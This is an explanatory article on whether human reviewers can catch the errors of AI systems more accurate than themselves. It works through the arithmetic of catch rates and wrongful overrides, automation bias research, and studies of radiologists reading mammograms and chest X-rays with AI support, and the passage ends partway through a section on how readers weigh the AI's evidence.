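# Can people catch the mistakes of AI systems that are more accurate than they are?

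## What a reviewer must do to improve on a more accurate AI

In human review of AI, a person checks what an AI system has produced and may accept, change or reject it. For example, a radiologist looks at a mammogram that software has already marked, a programmer reads code that a language model has written, or a judge deciding on bail sees a computed risk score. Many people call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop", and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call it a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but warn that overseers miss wrong outputs and introduce errors and biases of their own.

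AI systems are now more accurate than the people who check them on a growing number of tasks, but a reviewer can still help by catching errors in cases they would get right themselves. Suppose an AI gets 95 cases in 100 right and its reviewer, working alone, gets 85. If the reviewer is right on three of the five cases the AI gets wrong, and always knows which of the two to trust, they would reach 98 together. Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. If the reviewer also gets all five of those cases wrong, there is nothing to gain. Review is most promising when an AI that is strong on average has a blind spot, a class of inputs on which it reliably fails, because the reviewer can learn where to look.

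The reviewer doesn't get a list of the three cases, though, and has to notice that an answer is wrong and then replace it with the right one. A person can do one without the other. For example, a doctor may rightly doubt an AI's diagnosis but replace it with a different wrong one. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate monitoring from intervening, because an overseer needs both the understanding to notice a problem and the means to act on it. A reviewer who notices 60% of an AI's errors and can correct two thirds of those corrects 40% of all its errors.

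### The arithmetic of a review

Every reviewed answer ends in one of four ways. The AI was right or wrong, and the reviewer let its answer stand or changed it. Let a be the AI's accuracy. Let c be the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. A wrongful override is a reviewer's change of a correct AI answer to a wrong one, and w is the share of correct AI answers so changed. The four outcomes then take up these shares of all cases:

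| | Reviewer lets the answer stand | Reviewer changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Right answer kept: a(1 − w) | Wrongful override: aw |
| AI wrong | Error survives: (1 − a)(1 − c) | Error caught: (1 − a)c |

The table fits yes-or-no questions exactly. When a question has more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which uses the same accounting for methods that overrule a majority vote, counts these swaps separately because they don't change accuracy. Here they count as errors that survive.

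Adding the two cells that end in a right answer gives the accuracy after review:

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting a, the accuracy without any review, leaves (1 − a)c − aw: errors caught minus right answers spoiled. Review helps when that difference is positive, which means

w < c(1 − a)/a

If an AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, then in 1,000 cases the AI makes 50 mistakes and the reviewer corrects 20. The reviewer improves accuracy only if they spoil fewer than 20 of the AI's 950 right answers, or about 2.1%. With the same 40% correction rate, accuracy falls to 94.15% if the reviewer spoils 3% of the right answers (w = 3%) and rises to 96.05% if they spoil 1%.

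The limit tightens quickly as the AI improves. The last column below gives the equivalent condition that c/w must exceed a/(1 − a), the odds that the AI is right.

| AI accuracy | Highest w if c = 40% | Highest w if c = 80% | c must exceed w by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 3 |
| 90% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 9 |
| 95% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 99 |

That ratio also appears in economics. *Optimal Integration*, a paper in *Management Science*, considers decisions that pass through several layers, human or machine, each of which can fix errors and add new ones. It measures a layer's quality as its ability to correct errors divided by the new errors it introduces, and the best order puts the highest-quality layer last. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives the same rule for yes-or-no decisions. It expected that a human would probably make the final decision,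 though the rule does not guarantee this.

How often a reviewer overrides the AI is nearly useless by itself for judging whether they improve on it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only its wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only its right ones.

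In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in German listings were reasonable or too high. Participants saw an AI model's verdict on each listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on 75% of them. The group that saw only the model's overall verdict rejected a right verdict on 24.2% of all trials and corrected a wrong one on 10.9%. That makes w about 32% and c about 44%. With that catch rate, w would have to be below about 15% for the group to improve on the model. The group finished at 61.8%, some 13 points below what it would have scored by accepting every verdict. A pooled analysis of 106 experiments, which Mishra and colleagues cite, also found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

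The two rates also tend to move together. In the group that saw the most of the AI's workings, w fell to about 23%, but c also fell, to about 35%. People agreed with the AI more often, but there was little sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. Since the AI was usually right, agreeing more raised their score to 66.9%, still short of 75%.

Often a person forms a view before seeing the AI's, and then keeping a wrong answer when the AI is correct does the same damage as a wrongful override. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models this set-up with a formula that includes the reviewer's unaided accuracy, h. If reviewer and AI err independently and nobody abandons an answer on which both agree, then w is (1 − h) times the share of correct advice refused by reviewers who disagree with it, and c is h times the share of wrong advice refused by reviewers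 who disagree with it. In the ten datasets the paper analyses, people who disagreed with a correct AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time, and people who disagreed with a wrong one kept their own answer 80% of the time.

The reviewer from the opening example is right 85% of the time alone and checks an AI that is right 95% of the time. With those habits, this reviewer would have a catch rate of 68%, but w would be almost 10%, above the limit of 3.6%, and the final accuracy would be about 89%. That is better than the reviewer alone but worse than the AI alone. A study that compares only people with AI against people without it would measure the improvement but not the loss.

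### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose instead that a missed AI error is k times as bad as a wrongful override. Review is then worthwhile when w is below k·c(1 − a)/a. With k = 10, review of the 95% accurate AI is worthwhile as long as the reviewer overrides less than 21% of its right answers. The reviewer with w = 3%, who lowered accuracy, is now well worth having.

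This is the best argument for keeping a weaker reviewer, but it has to be made carefully. In most work, the harm from a mistake depends on the kind of mistake, not on who made it. A missed cancer is as bad when a radiologist dismisses a correct AI warning as when the AI gives no warning. So one has to split accuracy into sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that are flagged, such as the share of women with cancer whom the AI flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that are left unflagged.

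Screening shows why the split matters. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America have breast cancer. If an AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% screens 10,000 women, 40 of whom have cancer, it flags 36 of the cancers and misses four. It also flags 498 of the 9,960 healthy women. Its accuracy is about 95%, while a program that clears everybody, and so finds no cancers, is 99.6% accurate.

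Suppose a reviewer checks the women whom the AI cleared, finds one of the four missed cancers, and needlessly recalls 1% of the healthy women, about 95. Accuracy drops by almost a percentage point. The review was still worthwhile if finding one more cancer justifies 95 needless recalls, and plenty of people would say it does. But if the reviewer also dismisses one of the AI's 36 correct warnings, the review finds no more cancers overall, and 95 women are still recalled needlessly. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, describes this trade-off in general terms. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold for acting depends on how common the signal is and on the ratio of harms to benefits.

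Review also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when a person should review entries that software reads from financial documents. Let q be the chance that an entry is right, r the chance that it is still wrong after review, v the cost of review and L the loss from an error. Review is worthwhile only if q is below 1 − r − v/L. If r is 2% and review costs 2% of the loss, the threshold is 96%, so an entry with a 97% chance of being right should be accepted without review. The paper notes that a working version may need to account for differences in reviewers' skill and for errors that review introduces.

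Rules like this one lead to selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. This depends on the AI being calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the AI is 99% confident in a wrong answer, no one checks it.

### An old worry about automation

Engineers ran into this problem in power stations and chemical plants long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. When the computer considers more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate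 in the first place, the operator has no clear basis for doing even that. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote.

Bainbridge also points out that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Requiring a written log does not make operators pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge adds that skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency may be inexperienced. A reviewer's c can therefore fall as the machine improves, at the same time as the limit on w tightens.

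Recent work gives other reasons why people may put too little effort into checking AI. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the finished work, the cost of getting people to put any effort into checking grows without bound as the AI improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers who overrate an AI reduce their own effort too quickly, so that over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps on their own. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve.

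In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested this worry in experiments, some of them with professional pilots in airline-type cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as using automated cues in place of vigilant searching and thinking. It leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because there was no automated warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong automated instruction despite other available evidence against it.

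Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a test of 80 students flying a simple simulated aircraft. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always accurate. On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

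In Skitka's experiment, students using an automated aid were about two thirds of a percentage point more accurate than the aid itself. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, while unaided people were right on about 84. On average, the aided students got 5.64 of the 12 events right where the aid was wrong, a catch rate of 47%. They got 4.97 of the other 88 wrong, so w was 5.6%, below the formula's limit of 6.4% for that catch rate. People usually cite the experiment as proof that automation makes us careless, and it did on the 12 events where the aid was wrong.

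A follow-up with 144 students tested several remedies. Neither a second crew member nor a prompt to "verify" beside each instruction affected either type of error. Teaching people about automation bias beforehand cut the average number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them catch events that the aid failed to announce.

People also err in the opposite direction. Automation neglect is giving an AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate, and algorithm appreciation is the reverse, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the broader terms over-reliance and under-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and rejecting correct advice, respectively.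 Over-reliance lowers c and under-reliance raises w. When the AI is very accurate, a little under-reliance is enough to do more harm than over-reliance.

### Two cautions about the experiments

Researchers studying how people handle AI errors include many errors in their experiments so that there are enough to study. The car-price AI was wrong one time in four and Skitka's aid about one time in eight. A system in use may fail once in a hundred cases or less, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports an experiment that added test cases to the normal workload of a breast-screening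 practice, where only about 1% of women had cancer even with the additions. The radiologists missed more cancers there than in a laboratory session with many cancers.

Those studies concern tumours and search targets, but a reviewer looking for rare AI mistakes is in much the same position. An experiment with many planted errors therefore probably overstates the everyday catch rate. It may also overstate the wrongful-override rate. In the field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more targets when targets were rare, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Bainbridge predicted that operators would stop trusting a machine that was made to fail unusually often, and distrustful reviewers override more. Both c and w, and therefore the sum, may differ between the laboratory and the clinic.

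The other caution is that the AI is not more accurate than people in every study of AI advice. In one of the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, about chance, and the AI scored 87%. In another, on whether book reviews were positive or negative, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, so a reviewer who ignored the AI completely would still have improved on it.

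## Mammograms in which the AI misses a cancer or marks a healthy breast

Researchers have studied how people review AI in breast screening, both in the laboratory and on hundreds of thousands of real patients. A screening mammogram is usually a set of four X-rays, two of each breast, of a woman who has no symptoms. The person reading it looks for signs of cancer, such as a mass, distorted tissue or specks of calcium, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

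Many European programmes use double reading, in which two people read every mammogram. In Germany the two radiologists work independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference. British centres call the equivalent step arbitration. Some centres use it only when the two readers disagree, and others use it for every woman whom either reader wants to recall.

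Radiologists grade what they find with BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Its main categories are 1 (nothing abnormal), 2 (benign), 3 (probably benign), 4 (suspicious) and 5 (very likely cancer). In the German screening unit described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a case goes to the consensus conference if either reader grades it 4 or 5. A mistake between 3 and 4 therefore matters much more than one between 1 and 2, because it can change whether the case goes to the conference.

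### A simulated AI that was wrong 12 times

In 2023 the Cologne radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in almost 80% of cases when the AI's suggestion was right and in less than 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, fell from 82% to 45.5%.

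Those second figures are catch rates, the share of the AI's errors that each group corrected. The simulated AI was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms, so a group that corrects 45.5% of its errors improves on its accuracy only if the group changes fewer than 19.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The experienced radiologists changed about 18% and would have been right on about 71% of the mammograms, one point above the AI. The inexperienced ones would have been right on about 62%.

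This comparison can't show whether the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. The 82% and the 45.5% come from different mammograms rather than from the same ones read with and without a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got right by themselves. Dratsch proposed several safeguards, including showing the system's confidence and teaching users how it reasons, though an explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports.

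### The same readers with and without a real AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten readers from the British screening programme performed with and without AI. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, which outlines suspicious regions and scores each out of 100. The software displayed every region that scored 10 or more.

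The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them, marked 14 healthy women as suspicious, and was right about the other 32 (26 cancers and six healthy women). Its 53% accuracy on these cases therefore doesn't show whether it would be better or worse than the people reading the mammograms in ordinary work.

When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, so the typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone and five or six with the AI. When the AI marked a healthy breast, median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 women alone and five or six with the AI. Over all 28 cases in which the AI was wrong, the typical reader was right about 13 times without it and 11 times with it.

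When the AI missed a cancer, readers made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) than they did without AI, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47. When it falsely marked a healthy breast, their fixations were shorter than without AI, 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. Correct AI output changed neither the rate nor the length of fixations.

When the AI marks a spot, the reader can check whether that spot is cancer, and an experienced reader can often see quickly that a mark is false and move on. When the AI misses a cancer, the reader has to keep searching without knowing whether there is anything to find, and the lack of a warning gives them a reason to stop early. Skitka's students made the same error of omission.

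That does not explain why readers did better with a false mark than with no AI at all. These were difficult mammograms, and without AI the typical reader would have recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, six of ten readers working without AI marked something for recall on a normal mammogram, but only two did when the AI displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Low scores may have reassured readers about patches that already worried them. If so, the readers were following the AI here too, and the better specificity is not evidence that they are good at resisting false alarms. Taib and colleagues describe readers looking at the false marks more quickly and superficially.

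The changes in gaze were also small, about 6% fewer fixations and 4% shorter ones, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked directly at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

In ordinary screening, readers who take the absence of an AI mark as a sign that a breast is healthy would usually be right. Lehnen and colleagues followed 15,356 women, of whom 115 had cancers that the radiologists or the software found, about 7.5 in every 1,000. Their AI, Transpara, was a different product from the one Taib and colleagues tested. Among the 14,133 women it did not flag, there were 13 known cancers, or 0.9 in every 1,000, about an eighth of the overall rate. In the test by Taib and colleagues, 14 of the 20 mammograms that the AI classed as clear contained cancer, so the same inference was wrong for most of them.

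But everyday reading may be no safer for women whose cancers the AI misses. These cancers are so rare that the catch rate in a clinic could be lower than 39%.

The study was small and used one company's software. The readers had little experience of AI, and all of them did the unaided reading first. Other experiments have had better results. RSNA (2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane cites another paper, published a week after Taib and colleagues', in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. These findings are compatible, since Skitka's aided students also did better overall and worse where the aid failed.

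Taib and colleagues advise companies to set their thresholds so that the AI misses as few cancers as possible, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against adding marks, because the median reading time was 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. Companies can do both only if the software improves, since a lower threshold produces more marks.

Two editorials accompanied the paper in the journal *Radiology*. In one, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases. In the other, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital argued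 that researchers should evaluate the whole diagnostic system, including the people who read the mammograms, and not the algorithm alone.

### Correcting an AI and correcting a colleague

Researchers can use double reading to test whether people check an AI more or less strictly than they check each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists in France act as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram had boxes around anything the first reader found suspicious. The first reader was randomly either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists, and the second reader learned which in a random half of the cases. The second reader could confirm or dismiss each box and add new ones.

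When first reads were equally right or equally wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision if the first reader was the AI rather than a person (odds ratio 2.14). The researchers attribute most of this difference to second readers being more willing to dismiss false alarms from the AI. Knowing that the first reader was an AI also raised the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

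But the AI was the weaker first reader. It found about as many cancers as the radiologists, because the researchers had set its threshold to match them, but it was right about only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. Overall accuracy was 74.0% for the AI and 84.5% for the radiologists. The second readers closed most of this gap, with final accuracy at 80.8% when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a person had.

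They also had good reason to be strict, because each had read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes before starting. Reviewers may not scrutinize an AI as closely when it is more accurate than they are, and they should correct it less often.

Across all 1,760 readings, including both human and AI first readers, the second readers corrected 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%) and 193 of 394 false alarms (49%). They changed 68 of 1,314 correct first reads (5.2%) to wrong ones. They caught missed cancers at almost the same rate as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, although the two studies were designed very differently.

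How often second readers caught a false alarm from the AI depended on what it had marked. They dismissed 63% of the benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse calcium deposits, and 46% of the fine ones, but only 21% of the benign masses. Their strictness also led them to dismiss 13 correct cancer findings, all of them from the AI. Since the AI made about half of the first reads, that is roughly 8% of the cancers it found.

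### Two large screening programmes

In MASAI, the largest randomised trial, Swedish researchers assigned almost 106,000 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the examinations with the highest score, and one read the rest. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

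Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

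MASAI compared two ways of organising the work, and its published comparisons don't include the AI on its own. They therefore can't show whether the AI outperformed the radiologists or how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. They do make it unlikely that automation bias cancels the benefit of AI in practice.

Rough arithmetic with the German figures suggests why. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, Transpara found 88.7% of the known cancers and the average reader found 76.5%, though the AI also flagged more healthy women. It missed 13 cancers. If seeing its output had lowered a reader's chance of finding each of those by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the reader would have missed about four more cancers. The AI also found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. The ten cancers gained and the four lost are not quite equivalent, because all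 nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that usually grows slowly, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in everyday screening at 12 sites in Germany. The 119 radiologists could choose case by case whether to use an AI-supported viewer. The AI tagged the examinations it was confident were normal, more than half of the total. It rated a few others highly suspicious, and for these the viewer had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without help, and if they judged the examination unsuspicious, an alert showed them the suspicious region and prompted them to reconsider.

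After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI. The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI viewer for the easy examinations and switched to other software for the rest. Much of the gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that does not always become dangerous.

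The safety net is a good design for radiologists who might rely on the AI, because they have already searched the whole image when the alert appears. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, and those cases led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls for each cancer.

Radiologists achieved much less by reviewing examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Among the 154,891 such examinations in the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 94 needless recalls for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the main analysis, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. The radiologists therefore added very little to the AI's judgement on these examinations, although the study did not test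 the AI alone on all of them.

The same figures show a faint sign of automation bias. Radiologists reading without AI found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal (0.23 per 1,000), compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. But both groups sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference, and the AI group would probably have sent fewer if the "normal" tag had made its readers less careful. The difference in cancers found could easily have another cause, since there were only 45 cancers in total and radiologists chose which viewer to use.

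### How often readers dismiss a correct alert

Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, just over half of those they saw. When the study was published, nobody knew how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, because women who aren't recalled get no further tests. The rejections may have spared many healthy women a recall, but radiologists may also have rejected some correct alerts.

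ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, gives a better idea of how readers treat an AI compared with a colleague. Two radiologists and Lunit's software read every mammogram, and any that at least one of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion. One radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, so the AI was at least a fair substitute for the second reader.

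In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared women flagged by one radiologist alone with women flagged by the AI alone. After discussion, 14.2% of the 1,858 women flagged by one radiologist were recalled, and nine of those recalled (3.4%) had cancer. Of the 1,886 women flagged by the AI, 4.6% were recalled, and 19 of those recalled (22%) had cancer.

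That looks like automation neglect, and the researchers think radiologists may underestimate the software. But they also suggest another explanation, that the AI reacts to signs that are less obvious to a person. A panel that can't see anything wrong has little reason to recall the woman. Only later diagnoses could show how many of the 1,800 rejected flags were correct.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had those later diagnoses in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old mammograms from two London centres, with more than three years of follow-up for 45,602 women, and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in normal work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* separately compared the same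 AI with first readers. The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the readers, and a slightly lower specificity, 94.3% against 95.2%. The sensitivities are low because they include cancers found up to 39 months later. Of the AIs that readers reviewed in these breast studies, this one has the strongest evidence of being more accurate than the readers.

The first reader and the AI together flagged 65.4% of the women who had cancer or would develop it. After arbitration, 49.2% were still flagged, so the arbitrators had dropped about a quarter of the correct flags. With two human readers, the share fell from 55.7% to 48.0%, a loss of about one in seven. Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. For interval cancers, it reduced the combined sensitivity of the first reader and the AI from 32.4% to 8.8%.

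The arbitrators also spared about 3,900 healthy women a needless recall, about 33 for each cancer they dismissed. In the end, screening with the AI was about as good as screening with two human readers, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0%. It needed about half as many first and second readings but 53% more arbitrations.

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI. Thirteen were for cancers that the original readers had found at screening, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next round. Warren and colleagues knew exactly where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of these, the AI had marked the wrong place, so it was right to recall the woman, but the arbitrators could not have found cancer where it had marked. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still decided not to recall the woman.

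## Chest X-rays read by radiologists with an AI more accurate than most of them

Researchers have measured how much weight radiologists reading chest X-rays give an AI's opinion and their own, which nobody could tell for the London arbitrators. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists the predictions of an AI that was more accurate than most of them. On average, their readings were no better than without the predictions. The first version of the paper, released in 2023, had the same main results.

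The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability that the patient has each finding on a list. Agarwal and colleagues concentrated on two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy patch where the lung should be full of air) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the middle of the chest).

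Every radiologist read some X-rays alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. This information can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. For each finding, the radiologists rated its probability on a slider and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

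Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once, but 33 in Vietnam read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so they would forget the cases. Another 35 read X-rays of 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. From these repeated readings, the researchers could see how a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changed when the AI's prediction appeared.

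### Whether the AI was the better reader

Doctors have no definitive test for most of these findings. To confirm an enlarged heart, for example, they need imaging, surgery or an autopsy. The researchers therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital to read the X-rays and histories of all 324 patients, and counted a finding as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. A reading is "correct" in this experiment if it agrees with these specialists.

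CheXpert beat 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85. The AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the finding than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI beat 90% of the radiologists on another measure, which also penalises probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

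The 78% depends on who sets the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists with the average opinion of the other participants, who had the history but no AI, CheXpert beat only 43% of the radiologists. That standard probably favours the radiologists, since they may share habits that the specialists and the AI don't. On cases where the specialists clearly agreed, CheXpert beat 61%. Among narrower findings, it beat 89% of the radiologists at spotting atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, but only 43% at spotting pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung. CheXpert was probably better than the typical participant on the two broad findings, but not on everything a radiologist looks for.

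The Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays agreed with the specialists about as often as the participants did, so the participants were not unusually weak.

### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

With the X-ray alone, a radiologist's probability differed from the standard (0 for absent, 1 for present) by 0.226 on average. Adding the AI's predictions increased this gap by 0.003, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Adding the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced the gap by 0.009, or 4%.

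The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. Seeing its probabilities narrowed the gap between those and their own by about 18%, and readings took 4% longer. Before starting, they had read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. At the end, only 16% said it was inaccurate. Some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no clear difference.

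CheXpert gives a probability, not a verdict, so the radiologist has no answer to accept or overturn, and the experiment has no catch rate or wrongful-override rate to compare with those from mammography. Access to the AI improved readings when the AI gave a finding a low probability, below 20%, and made them worse when the AI gave an uncertain one, between roughly 20% and 60%. It also improved readings when the radiologist had been unsure without the AI, and made them worse when the radiologist had been confident that the finding was absent.

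When a radiologist is rightly sure that a patient's lungs are clear, an AI that gives a 35% chance of an opacity offers little help and may make the radiologist less sure. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, though a later study that Agarwal and colleagues cite found larger gains among people who judged their own accuracy well.

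### Counting the same evidence twice

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. It is easiest to follow in odds. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, because the finding is three times as likely to be present as absent. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up in patients with the finding than in patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model is then:

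log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds before seeing the AI)

The numbers b and d are the weights a radiologist puts on the AI's evidence and on their own, respectively. For a perfect reasoner, both are 1. In this model, automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

A radiologist can also get the likelihood ratio wrong. The ratio should measure what the AI's prediction adds for someone who has already looked at the X-ray. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion uses the ratio that would be right for someone who had not seen the image. The researchers call this error signal dependence neglect, and it means counting the evidence that the radiologist and the AI share twice.

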